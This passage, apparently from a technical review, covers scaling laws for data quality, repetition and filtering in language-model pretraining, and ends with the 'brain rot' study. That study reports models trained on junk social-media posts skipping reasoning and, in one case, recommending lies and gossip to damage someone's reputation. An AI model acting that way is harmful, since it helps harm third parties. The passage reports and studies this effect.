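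The two estimators can also contradict each other. Subramanyam and colleagues require the deficiencies of independent datasets to add up in a combined dataset. Two datasets that each have a Q of 0.9 would then form one with a Q of 0.81, even though 10% of the data would still be corrupted. Their experiments used only the corruption rate.

The language-modelling experiment used a small eight-layer model, trained on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4 at seven quality levels from 1 down to 0.5, with three runs for each combination. In each damaged document, half the tokens were random. A parallel experiment on English–German translation used up to 2 million sentence pairs and replaced half the tokens in the damaged pairs with blank padding. The fitted γ was 0.401 for language modelling and 0.173 for translation.

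These constants give an exchange rate between noisy and clean text. Two datasets have the same predicted loss, for the same model, when D^β × Q^γ is equal for both, so

noisy tokens needed = clean tokens × Q^(−γ/β)

For language modelling, β is 0.396 and γ/β is 1.01. At Q = 0.5, the factor is 0.5^(−1.01), or 2.02.

| Q | Share of documents damaged | Noisy tokens equal to 1 billion clean ones |
|---|---|---|
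| 0.9 | 10% | 1.11 billion |
| 0.75 | 25% | 1.34 billion |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.02 billion |

In the last row, 1.01 billion of the 2.02 billion tokens come from undamaged documents. The damaged documents therefore did not help the model, even though half the tokens in each were unchanged. Damage mattered less in translation, where the factor at Q = 0.5 was only 1.62, possibly because padding removes words without replacing them with misleading ones.

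The exponent γ describes how data quality affects the loss. The matching exponent for tokens is γ/β, which is 1.01 for language modelling and 0.69 for translation. In the theory of noisy measurements, the number of effective samples falls in proportion to quality, so the exponent is 1. For randomly flipped labels it is about 2, so a dataset with 10% wrong labels is worth as much as a clean one 64% of its size. Subramanyam and colleagues read the low values of γ as a sign that models withstand corruption better than theory predicts. Measured by γ/β, the language modelling result almost exactly matches the theory of noisy measurements, and only the translation result shows more robustness than it predicts.

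The law also fits less well at the largest data size. Here is how much the loss rose when Q fell from 1 to 0.5:

| Training tokens | Measured rise | Rise predicted by the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 0.09 | 0.05 |

At 10 billion tokens, noise did nearly twice the damage that the formula predicts. Developers would want to extrapolate to the larger datasets used in practice, where the formula may overvalue noisy text. The exchange rate between noisy and clean text also depends on the test text. When Subramanyam and colleagues measured the same models' loss on a different collection, the constants implied that 1.82 billion noisy tokens at Q = 0.5 would match 1 billion clean ones.

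Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one model size per task, so their experiments don't test the size term. Their claim that better data can make up for a smaller model follows from the formula, not from a comparison of models. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for most bad web text, because spam, advertising and confident errors are fluent and a model can learn their patterns. To support their use of noise, they showed that a document's meaning, as an embedding model represents it, drifts steadily as they add more. This confirms that the noise destroys meaning, but a fluent false article keeps its meaning and would need a different measure.

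### Datasets that change every constant

Weighting tokens by quality can change only the data term of a scaling law. Q works this way, and so does a factor in Sedova and colleagues' law that counts each token of scarce, valuable text as several ordinary ones. Goyal and colleagues had already rejected a similar approach for mixtures. If each band of data loses usefulness at its own rate, the average usefulness of the mixture changes during training, but the approach assumes that only the amount of effective data changes.

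Ardalani and colleagues tested the question on real web text. Their collection, QualityPajama, contains 23 datasets. Fourteen were made with filters that remove offensive pages, badly formatted pages or duplicates, or that select pages by sentence length or PageRank. For the other nine, a Mistral model rewrote pages as encyclopaedia-style articles, textbook chapters or questions and answers, which the researchers used alone or mixed with the original text. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, never repeating text, and fitted the five Chinchilla constants separately for each dataset.

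These constants did not improve steadily as filtering became stricter. The exponent α, for which higher is better, rose after offensive pages were removed, fell after garbled pages were removed, fell again after pages with low PageRank were removed, and rose after deduplication. When one constant improved, another also tended to get worse. Filtered datasets with a higher β, which lowers the loss, nearly always had a higher B, which raises it (the rank correlation between β and B was 0.96). Some of this link may come from the fitting itself, since a larger B can cancel out a larger β over a limited range of dataset sizes.

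The next table gives the published constants for the question-and-answer datasets. The last two columns give the losses these constants predict for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and for one with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, like Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Training text | A | α | B | β | E | Loss at 1 billion parameters | Loss at 405 billion parameters |
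|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 3,367 | 0.38 | 4,202 | 0.321 | 1.42 | 4.77 | 1.80 |
| One third rewritten | 5,445 | 0.41 | 4,791 | 0.341 | 1.41 | 3.99 | 1.66 |
| Two thirds rewritten | 14,201 | 0.48 | 4,194 | 0.337 | 1.53 | 3.63 | 1.72 |
| All rewritten | 14,378 | 0.47 | 1,586 | 0.291 | 1.43 | 3.87 | 1.71 |

With these constants, no fixed number of original tokens can replace each token of a better dataset. Matching the mixture that is two-thirds rewritten takes about 12 times as many original tokens at the smaller size, but only about three times as many at the larger one. Rewriting also changed the size term, which fell from 1.28 to 0.68 for a model with 1 billion parameters. In the formula, adding more text does not change this term.

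The best mixture also changes with model size, from two thirds rewritten text at the smaller size to one third at the larger. This reversal is fragile because it depends on the difference in E between the two mixtures, 1.53 against 1.41. With equal values of E, the mixture with more rewritten text would stay ahead. The largest models in the rewriting experiments had about 3 billion parameters, so the prediction also extrapolates to models more than a hundred times larger.

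The constants also determine how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. At Llama 3.1's budget, the optimal model size differs by a factor of up to 14 between the fits for different filtered datasets, and the optimal number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of up to 182. If these estimates are even roughly right, the usual advice of about 20 tokens per parameter holds only for data similar to the data used in the original fit.

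The estimated compute savings can be just as dramatic. Removing exact duplicates cut the text by only 17%, but the fitted curves imply that a developer could then reach the same loss with a hundredth of the compute. A gain that large would be obvious in ordinary training comparisons, yet no comparison in which researchers removed duplicates came close to it. The curves probably exaggerate a real but smaller benefit.

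### Unstable constants and the choice of test text

Ardalani and colleagues tested how reliable their own fits were. They paired the 23 training sets with 13 test texts, which gave 299 combinations, and fitted the formula to about 40 models for each. In 59% of the combinations, the fitted value of E was below 0.1. This is implausibly low for an ideal predictor's loss, and a mismatch between training and test text should raise that minimum further. Failures were most common for specialised test texts such as code and academic papers, where over 90% of fits failed. The failure rate fell with more training runs, from 82% with fewer than 30 models to 26% with more than 45.

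To address this, they added a penalty that pulls E towards an estimate based on word frequencies in the two texts. The share of failed fits dropped to 3.3%, and the datasets still had clearly different constants, which is good evidence that the differences are real. Individual predictions were still imprecise, with the standard deviation of a predicted loss averaging 45% of the prediction. The rankings and savings in the main part of their study come from fits without the penalty.

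Goyal and colleagues also found many sets of constants that matched their curves very well, but some of these predicted mixtures badly, so they tried every combination on a grid. Mlodozeniec and Frei found similar ambiguity in laws with no quality term, and each constant added for quality creates more ways for a fit to go wrong. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the form of scaling laws may itself be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

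A more basic problem is that the answer depends on the test text. Ardalani and colleagues ranked the datasets by each constant separately for every test text and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean the datasets ranked in the same order on every test text. For the filtered datasets, the average correlations were between 0.32 and 0.46, so a filter that looks good on books may look mediocre on legal documents. For the rewritten datasets, they were higher, at 0.54 for E and 0.76 to 0.91 for the other constants. Rewriting changes a text more than most filters do, which may make its effects easier to detect on any test.

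### InfoLaw: quality, repetition and model size together

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, combine quality, repetition and model size in a single quantity. The group, mostly at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, started from 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text. They scored each document with the average of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers and divided the pool into six bands, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. Their law describes training as the accumulation of information:

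information = the sum, over all bands, of f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

M is the number of distinct tokens in the training set from a given band, R is the average number of passes through them, K is the total number of training tokens, and the density f is the information per token in that band. The rate λ describes how quickly a model absorbs repeated text, and it rises with model size. In the fitted law, f falls by about 60% from each band to the next, so a token from the third band carries about 16% as much information as one from the first.

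Suppose that λ/log K is 0.12. One pass then collects 11% of the information in a band, eight passes collect 62% and 16 passes collect 85%. The ninth pass adds only 38% as much as the first, while fresh text from the second band adds 40% as much, so the second band is now the better choice. A larger model has a higher λ, so it learns the information in the best band in fewer passes and benefits from lower bands sooner.

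The predicted loss is

L = 3.7373 × information^(−0.0441)

Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs, with nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three mixtures of the bands. They used it to predict results for other mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. A scaling law based on compute alone predicted losses that were too low for the larger models, because it did not account for repetition.

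Those errors are small partly because doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%. An error of 0.96% in the loss therefore corresponds to misjudging the information by about 24%. Distinguishing similar mixtures is a harder test of the law. For 25 random mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to discard poor mixtures but not to find the best one.

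Liu and colleagues then had the law choose from 100,000 random mixtures for each model size and training length, assuming a pool of 500 billion tokens. These are four of the results, with the number of passes through the top band that each mixture implies:

| Parameters | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
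| 1.2 billion | 200 billion | 92.6% | 6.6% | 0.6% | 7 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 49.6% | 49.2% | 0.7% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 200 billion | 61.9% | 37.6% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 39.5% | 38.7% | 21.4% | 16 |

Under the fitted law, the best mixture shifts from quality towards diversity as models get larger and training runs get longer. The direction agrees with Goyal and colleagues' results for images and Sedova and colleagues' for text. Even the most varied mixture in the table takes over 99% of its tokens from the best 40% of the pool, so the law gives no reason to stop filtering at these budgets. Liu and colleagues did not train models at the trillion-token lengths. They tested one recommended mixture, for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, and it gave a lower loss than the preset mixtures they trained for comparison.

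The law's formula for f also assumes that every band is less informative than the one above it, which the audits of quality scores call into question. The fit can therefore estimate how steeply quality falls with the score, but it can't show that a middle band is best. Nait Saada and colleagues' conditioning test, which used a different classifier, suggested that the middle bands are best. Liu and colleagues also derived their loss from accuracy on five benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU, on which both classifiers are known to do well. A band's density therefore measures how much its text helps with questions of that kind, and a law fitted to novels or medical text might rank the same bands differently.

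## High-compute experiments: when unfiltered data wins

InfoLaw covers training runs of at most a trillion tokens, but developers of the largest models need far more text than strict filters leave. Li and colleagues' DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, or 5.3 passes through the dataset. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter, which makes the shortage worse.

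Developers with too little filtered text can repeat it or loosen the filter. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which works better, largely because some use much more compute than others relative to the text available.

### What a repeated token is worth

The usual reference point comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 models on parts of C4, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. After four passes through 44 billion tokens, a model of that size had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that had read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe the decline, they replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number:

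D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. This is what the formula gives for DCLM-Baseline:

| Passes | Tokens read | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 15.2 trillion | 14.1 trillion | 85% |
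| 10 | 38 trillion | 29.5 trillion | 57% |
| 16 | 60.8 trillion | 39.8 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 152 trillion | 56.6 trillion | 8% |

By this estimate, the trillion-parameter model would lose only about a tenth of the value of its 20 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens, it would lose half of their value. No number of passes could make the dataset worth more than about 61 trillion fresh tokens.

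Muennighoff and colleagues' law is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because it can't predict a loss that rises. A model that sees the same text too often overfits: it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. They compared the two laws by testing the best settings under each for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The settings from Muennighoff and colleagues' law, 950 million parameters and seven passes, gave a perplexity of 19.3. Those from the new law, 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, gave a lower, and so better, perplexity of 17.7.

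The number of useful passes over a dataset also depends on the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when training uses up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300 tokens per parameter. When they kept the text fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that on one collection of technical text, 16 passes beat eight for a model with 50 million parameters, but eight clearly beat 16 at 520 million. A developer who chooses the number of passes from trials on small models may therefore repeat the data too often when training a larger one.

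Stronger weight decay reduces overfitting. Weight decay is a standard setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues put the best value at 30 times standard practice when text is fixed and compute is unlimited.

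### Ten passes through a strict selection

With a modest version of this adjustment, repeated good text can replace a much larger amount of mediocre text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared DCLM-Baseline with the RefinedWeb-style dataset that Li and colleagues had filtered to make it, which is about ten times as large. Every model of a given size read the same total number of tokens, so ten passes through the small dataset competed with one pass through the large one. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and read 252 billion tokens. These are their DCLM scores after training on DCLM-Baseline:

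| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With weight decay tuned for each number of passes, training for up to ten passes on DCLM-Baseline beat training for one pass on the larger dataset, at compute budgets that differed by several orders of magnitude. The lead was even bigger on MMLU.

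The filtered text started with a higher score and lost value with repetition at a similar rate to the rest, so it could be repeated more times before falling behind. That number of repeats rose with the number of training tokens per parameter. When DCLM-Baseline had too few distinct tokens for the size of the model, repeating it worked less well than a single pass through the larger dataset.

Fang and colleagues also tried repeating some documents more than others. They started with a sample of 280 billion tokens that kept the duplicates found in DCLM-Baseline, and selected 138 billion to train models with 7 billion parameters. Keeping the duplicates gave a score of 34.1. Removing them and then including up to five copies of each document, with more copies of documents that had higher quality scores, gave 41.2. Most of that gain probably came from removing accidental duplicates, since simpler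 selections reached 40.4, but the result suggests that developers can vary how many times a page appears instead of only keeping or discarding it.

Fang and colleagues qualified their main result by warning that many passes through DCLM-Baseline would probably do worse than a few passes through the larger dataset if text became much scarcer than compute. A year later, a group at Stanford University tested such conditions, using the raw pool as the larger dataset.

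### Training until the text is used up

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto judged each dataset by the lowest loss that any model trained on it could reach, however much compute that took. On each one, they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. They also tuned the weight decay. Their main measure was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written text.

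The raw pool was Li and colleagues' 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. Since nobody at a university can train on all of that, Mohri and colleagues drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They applied five filters to the smallest sample:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words (at least two per page) | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition within the page | 45.3% | 304 million |
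| English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, which include the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The unfiltered pool went from producing the worst models to producing the best as compute increased. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually overtook all five filtered versions, and it did so earlier for larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool. For the 15-million-parameter model, the pool was still behind data from the four looser filters after 100 billion training tokens and seemed unlikely ever to catch up.

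The most surprising result is that models trained on the whole pool did better than models trained on the English-only selection, even though all three test texts are in English. Something in the discarded 72% helped models predict English. The comparison with DCLM-Baseline seems less fair, because 14 million tokens is very little for a large model. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, about seven times its share of the sample, and models trained on the raw pool still did better.

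These models are unusual, though. The best one had fewer than one distinct token per parameter, and its loss of 3.37 means it gave the correct next token a probability of only about 3.4% on average. The experiment shows what happens when text is extremely scarce, and its relevance to real training depends on whether the same thing happens with larger pools of text.

For that, the team compared only the raw pool and the RefinedWeb selection. With a billion parameters, the raw pool needed roughly this much training to beat the best result that the same model could get from the filtered text:

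| Size of the raw pool | Passes needed | Tokens read | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 |

A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training before the unfiltered data won. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data. An 80-million-parameter model could still do better with the smallest pool unfiltered than filtered, but with the 10-billion-token pool the fitted curves never crossed. Some crossing points are estimates, because the team extrapolated the loss curve when a run ended before the unfiltered pool had won. Beyond about 100 passes, the loss sometimes rose again despite the tuned weight decay, so a crossing that would need more than 100 passes may never happen.

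### Random strings and shuffled pages

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk text. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they shuffled the words in additional web pages. At most, the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original pool.

The smallest model did worse with either kind of junk. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every shuffled dataset except the most extreme one overtook the model trained on the original pool after about 11 billion training tokens. Random strings generally didn't help, but they did less harm as models grew. Adding a small amount (20% of the pool) slightly improved the results.

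A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model that reads "France" and "Paris" on the same page can learn that they are related. The random strings contain no such information, so the small improvement may have come from making the real text harder to memorise.

Subramanyam and colleagues found that damaged documents contributed nothing, but they trained a small model and put the random tokens inside otherwise ordinary documents, where a model can't predict which word will be noise. Models can handle junk more easily when it fills a whole document.

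Such junk need not make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppose that a third of the training documents are ordinary and the rest are shuffled. A perfect predictor of this mixture gives an ordinary document at least a third of the probability that a perfect predictor of ordinary text would give it. The document's total surprisal therefore rises by at most ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. For a 400-token document, that is less than 0.003 nats per token.

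Most of this harm occurs at the start of a document, before the model has enough text to identify what kind of document it is. Mohri and colleagues observed this in a model with 330 million parameters, trained on a pool of text plus twice as much shuffled text. It predicted whole documents better than a model trained on the original pool alone, but it lost that advantage on the first token. A larger model could not avoid this problem, because it would also have no earlier text to use when predicting the first token, but the problem hardly matters for most uses of a language model.

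### Why size makes the difference

Mohri and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler model, which predicts a list of numbers Y by multiplying an input X by a matrix. The rank of the matrix, r, limits how many independent patterns it can store. The data come from several tasks, each with one pattern, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The lowest possible error is then

σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ) + noise

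where σ(1), σ(2) and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, and ρ is the number of patterns.

Suppose the data contain two junk patterns, with squared strengths of 9 and 4, and one useful pattern, with a squared strength of 1. The best matrix of rank 1 stores only the stronger junk pattern and has an error of 5 on top of the noise. At rank 2 the extra error is 1, because the useful pattern is still missing. At rank 3 the matrix stores all three patterns and the extra error is zero. Filtering out the junk would therefore help greatly at rank 1 but not at rank 3.

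This plausibly explains why small models need filters more than large ones do. It doesn't explain why shuffled pages can improve a model, because the theorem assumes unlimited data, in which case extra text can't help. The theorem also assumes that the input always reveals which task it belongs to. That assumption fails for fluent falsehoods, because the same words can come before a true answer and a false one, as in the example of antibiotics and viruses.

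Mohri and colleagues accept that such text would do harm, but argue that Common Crawl contains little of it. They searched the pool for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. These are the average numbers of pages:

| MMLU subject | Supports | Contradicts | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
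| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumber contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, which is reassuring for these subjects. But the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords so that the search would work, and few people write nonsense about obscure terms in genetics. The ratio could be very different for popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and health claims.

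They also derive a condition for when a filter improves a model's answer to a factual question. Let p be the share of relevant training examples that give the correct answer. Let q be the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of correct examples that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss on the correct answer by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × q)

For medical genetics, p, the share of pages that are correct, is about 0.92. A filter that kept half of the correct pages and a quarter of the wrong ones would have a q of 0.5 and lower the loss by only 0.04. If three quarters of the pages were wrong, the same filter would lower it by 0.47. In the genetics case, a filter that kept wrong pages at twice the rate of correct ones because they were better written would have a q of 2 and raise the loss by 0.08. Filtering out errors therefore helps most where errors are common,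 provided that the filter can detect them. Ordinary quality filters can't be relied on to do this, because the GPT-3-style filter scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets about equally.

### The extrapolation to 10^30 operations

Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute the full 240-trillion-token pool would need to beat its RefinedWeb selection. They extrapolated from the measured crossing points in two ways, once by fixing the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 600, as in DeepSeek V4, and once by fixing the number of passes over the data at four. Each assumption determines how much compute a given pool needs, and both led to an estimate of about 10^30 operations.

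The two estimates assume very different models. At 10^30 operations, 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool, while four passes means about 170 trillion parameters. If both estimates are right, the threshold hardly depends on how a developer divides the compute between model size and passes through the data. But both use the same crossing points, so their agreement is weak evidence that the trend continues.

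The trend would have to continue far beyond the range tested. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample, and 10^30 operations is over a billion times what the billion-parameter model needed to cross over on that sample. Compute estimates from ordinary scaling laws are already imprecise over much shorter extrapolations, so a hundredfold error in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

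The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold of 10^30 operations is about 2,000 times higher. Epoch AI also estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10^30 operations would come a little under five years after Grok 4. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of slower growth, to 10^29 operations by 2030.

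### Sparse models, duplicates and the choice of measure

All of their models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that mixtures of experts overfit sooner than dense models. With 80 million active parameters, dense models could repeat their data about eight times with little harm, but repetition began to harm mixtures of experts at four passes, and they fell behind the dense models at 32. The effect depended on the total number of parameters, including those that are inactive for a given token. Strong regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, removed much of the damage.

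Stricter filters lead to more repetition, so unfiltered text may become competitive earlier with sparse models. Jha and colleagues found that one pass through raw text from Li and colleagues' pool gave a lower loss than 32 passes through DCLM-Baseline, a ratio that roughly matches how much the filter removes. They expect that a moderately strict filter, with some repetition, would beat both. This qualifies the Stanford results, because a strict filter that loses to the raw pool isn't necessarily worse than every looser filter that Mohri and colleagues didn't try.

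Duplicates could weaken the case for the raw pool. A small random sample of the web contains few copies of the same page, but the full collection contains many. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much web data. A pool of 240 trillion tokens therefore contains much less distinct text than its size suggests, and even a single pass through it repeats some text. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this would change their conclusion, but their samples were too small to test it.

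The text also dates from before 2023, when the web contained little AI-generated writing. A newer pool might be worse, or a developer might enlarge the filtered dataset with synthetic text. Either would probably raise the amount of compute needed for the raw pool to produce a better model than the filtered dataset.

The main measure was loss, and the raw pool did best on all three test texts. This strengthens the result, because two of the texts are themselves filtered and the third is synthetic, so one would expect them to favour filtered training data. Trends on three benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, were roughly the same but much noisier, so they support the result less strongly.

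But the average loss can barely change even when a model is damaged in the way people worry about. Suppose a model learns a false answer, and the probability it gives the correct one falls from 90% to 30%. The surprisal of that token rises by 1.10, the same as the largest increase from the shuffled pages, and the average over 400 tokens again rises by less than 0.003. Mohri and colleagues also did no fine-tuning or reward training, so they could not tell whether models that start from raw web text turn out less truthful or harder to control.

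### Filtering with present budgets

The result gives developers no reason to stop filtering English web text now. In the Stanford experiments, the compute needed for unfiltered text to produce a better model than filtered text grows roughly with the square of the raw pool's size. By that rough rule, a training run the size of Grok 4's would do better with unfiltered text only if the whole raw pool had no more than about 5 trillion tokens. Common Crawl is far larger, so filtering still gives a better model at present compute budgets.

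Many languages have raw pools smaller than that, and a very large compute budget could already reach the crossing for them. This is speculative, since a developer would rarely use so much compute on one small language, and repeating a strict selection worked better at every budget tested in the German experiments in *Repetition over Diversity*.

With more compute, the best filters should become looser before they become useless, as *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* found for images. How fast this happens for text is uncertain. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* fits curves in which the best share of the pool to keep rises with compute to the power 0.25 for Nemotron-CC and 0.14 for Li and colleagues' version of RefinedWeb. At 10^23 operations, the best share is 30% for Nemotron-CC and 10% for RefinedWeb. If the curves continued, it would reach 100% at about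 10^25 operations for Nemotron-CC and 10^30 for RefinedWeb. The RefinedWeb figure happens to match the Stanford estimate, but it concerns text that has already passed the basic rules. The figures for the two pools are also so far apart that such extrapolations can settle little.

Most of the apparent conflict between Fang and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues comes from differences in how they set up their comparisons. Fang and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens, so a model saw the larger dataset only once and could not learn everything in it. Mohri and colleagues trained every model until more training stopped helping or the compute ran out. Fang and colleagues' larger dataset had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, which remove 87% of the raw pool, so their results don't measure the effect of leaving out filters altogether.

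Fang and colleagues argue that filtering will remain important at any compute budget, while Mohri and colleagues expect that eventually no existing filter will improve on raw Common Crawl. The Stanford experiments by Mohri's group are better evidence for the case where text is much scarcer than compute, because Fang's group didn't test it. But Mohri's group measured success mainly by loss, while Fang's used benchmark accuracy, on which strict filters tend to look best. A fair test would be to train larger models on filtered and unfiltered data until neither improved, then compare them on both measures.

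## Experiments with bad data: effects on model behaviour

The Stanford comparisons of raw and filtered text relied mainly on loss, which may barely change when a model starts to give a wrong answer. To study the effects on behaviour, other researchers have deliberately trained models on bad text, then tested how well they reason or whether they still refuse harmful requests. These experiments also show when good text dilutes the bad, as people who build very large training sets hope it will.

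### The "brain rot" study

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental effects of too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked whether something similar happens to language models. They took four chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, one from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, and continued their pretraining on posts from Twitter/X. They then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers), because continued pretraining makes a chat model worse at following instructions.

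The team defined junk in two ways. Under M1, a junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while a control post has over 100 tokens and lacks that level of engagement. Under M2, the language model GPT-4o mini sorted posts by content, with clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about a perfect life classed as junk, and accurate or thoughtful posts as control data. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and training made three passes over it.

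These are the M1 results for Llama 3 8B, the model that changed most overall:

| Test | Before | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| RULER, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| RULER-CWE | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
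| Psychopathy (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, and in its CWE task the model must list the text's most common words. AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, and another model rates how risky the responses are. The psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations. As an example of the change in safety, Texas A&M University's *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) describes a model that at first declined to explain how to tarnish somebody's reputation, but recommended lies and gossip after training on junk.

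Reasoning and long-text scores fell fairly steadily as the share of M1 junk rose. The pattern was weaker for M2. A model trained only on M2 junk scored 67.7% on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, compared with 76.6% for one trained on the M2 control data, but replacing a fifth of the junk with control posts raised the score to 77.6%.

The effect also varied between models. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the gap between M1 junk and control data was 14.9 points for Llama 3 8B but 3.9 to 6.7 for the three Qwen models. On RULER, the gap was 18.7 points for Llama 3 8B, 20.2 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.8 for the newest one.

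### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to sort the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge by type of failure. Most often, the model gave an answer with no reasoning, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. This accounted for 84% of the failures after training on M1 junk in their main analysis, and 75% in a separate count.

That separate count compared M1 junk (short, popular posts) with short posts not selected for popularity. Out of 1,172 questions, the model trained on the posts not selected for popularity got 402 wrong, about 120 of them without any reasoning. The model trained on M1 junk got 501 wrong, about 375 of them without reasoning. It made fewer errors of other kinds, so the popular posts seem mainly to have made the model stop reasoning.

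Without step-by-step reasoning, the ARC-Challenge gap between models trained on junk data and those trained on control data was 4.6 points, less than a third of the gap with reasoning. Shuo Xing told Texas A&M University that models pick up "bad cognitive habits", a phrase that describes this result better than "rot" does.

The habit was hard to remove with the methods the team tried. When GPT-4o mini criticised the damaged model's answers and the model revised them, six rounds brought skipped reasoning down to about its original rate. When the model had to criticise its own answers, it made more errors than before. More instruction tuning helped somewhat, and more pretraining on clean web text helped less. Here are the gaps to the original model before and after the best of these treatments:

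| Test | Gap after M1 junk | Gap after the best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | 20.0 points | 17.3 points |
| RULER | 22.9 points | 9 points |
| AdvBench risk | 27.4 points | 17.4 points |

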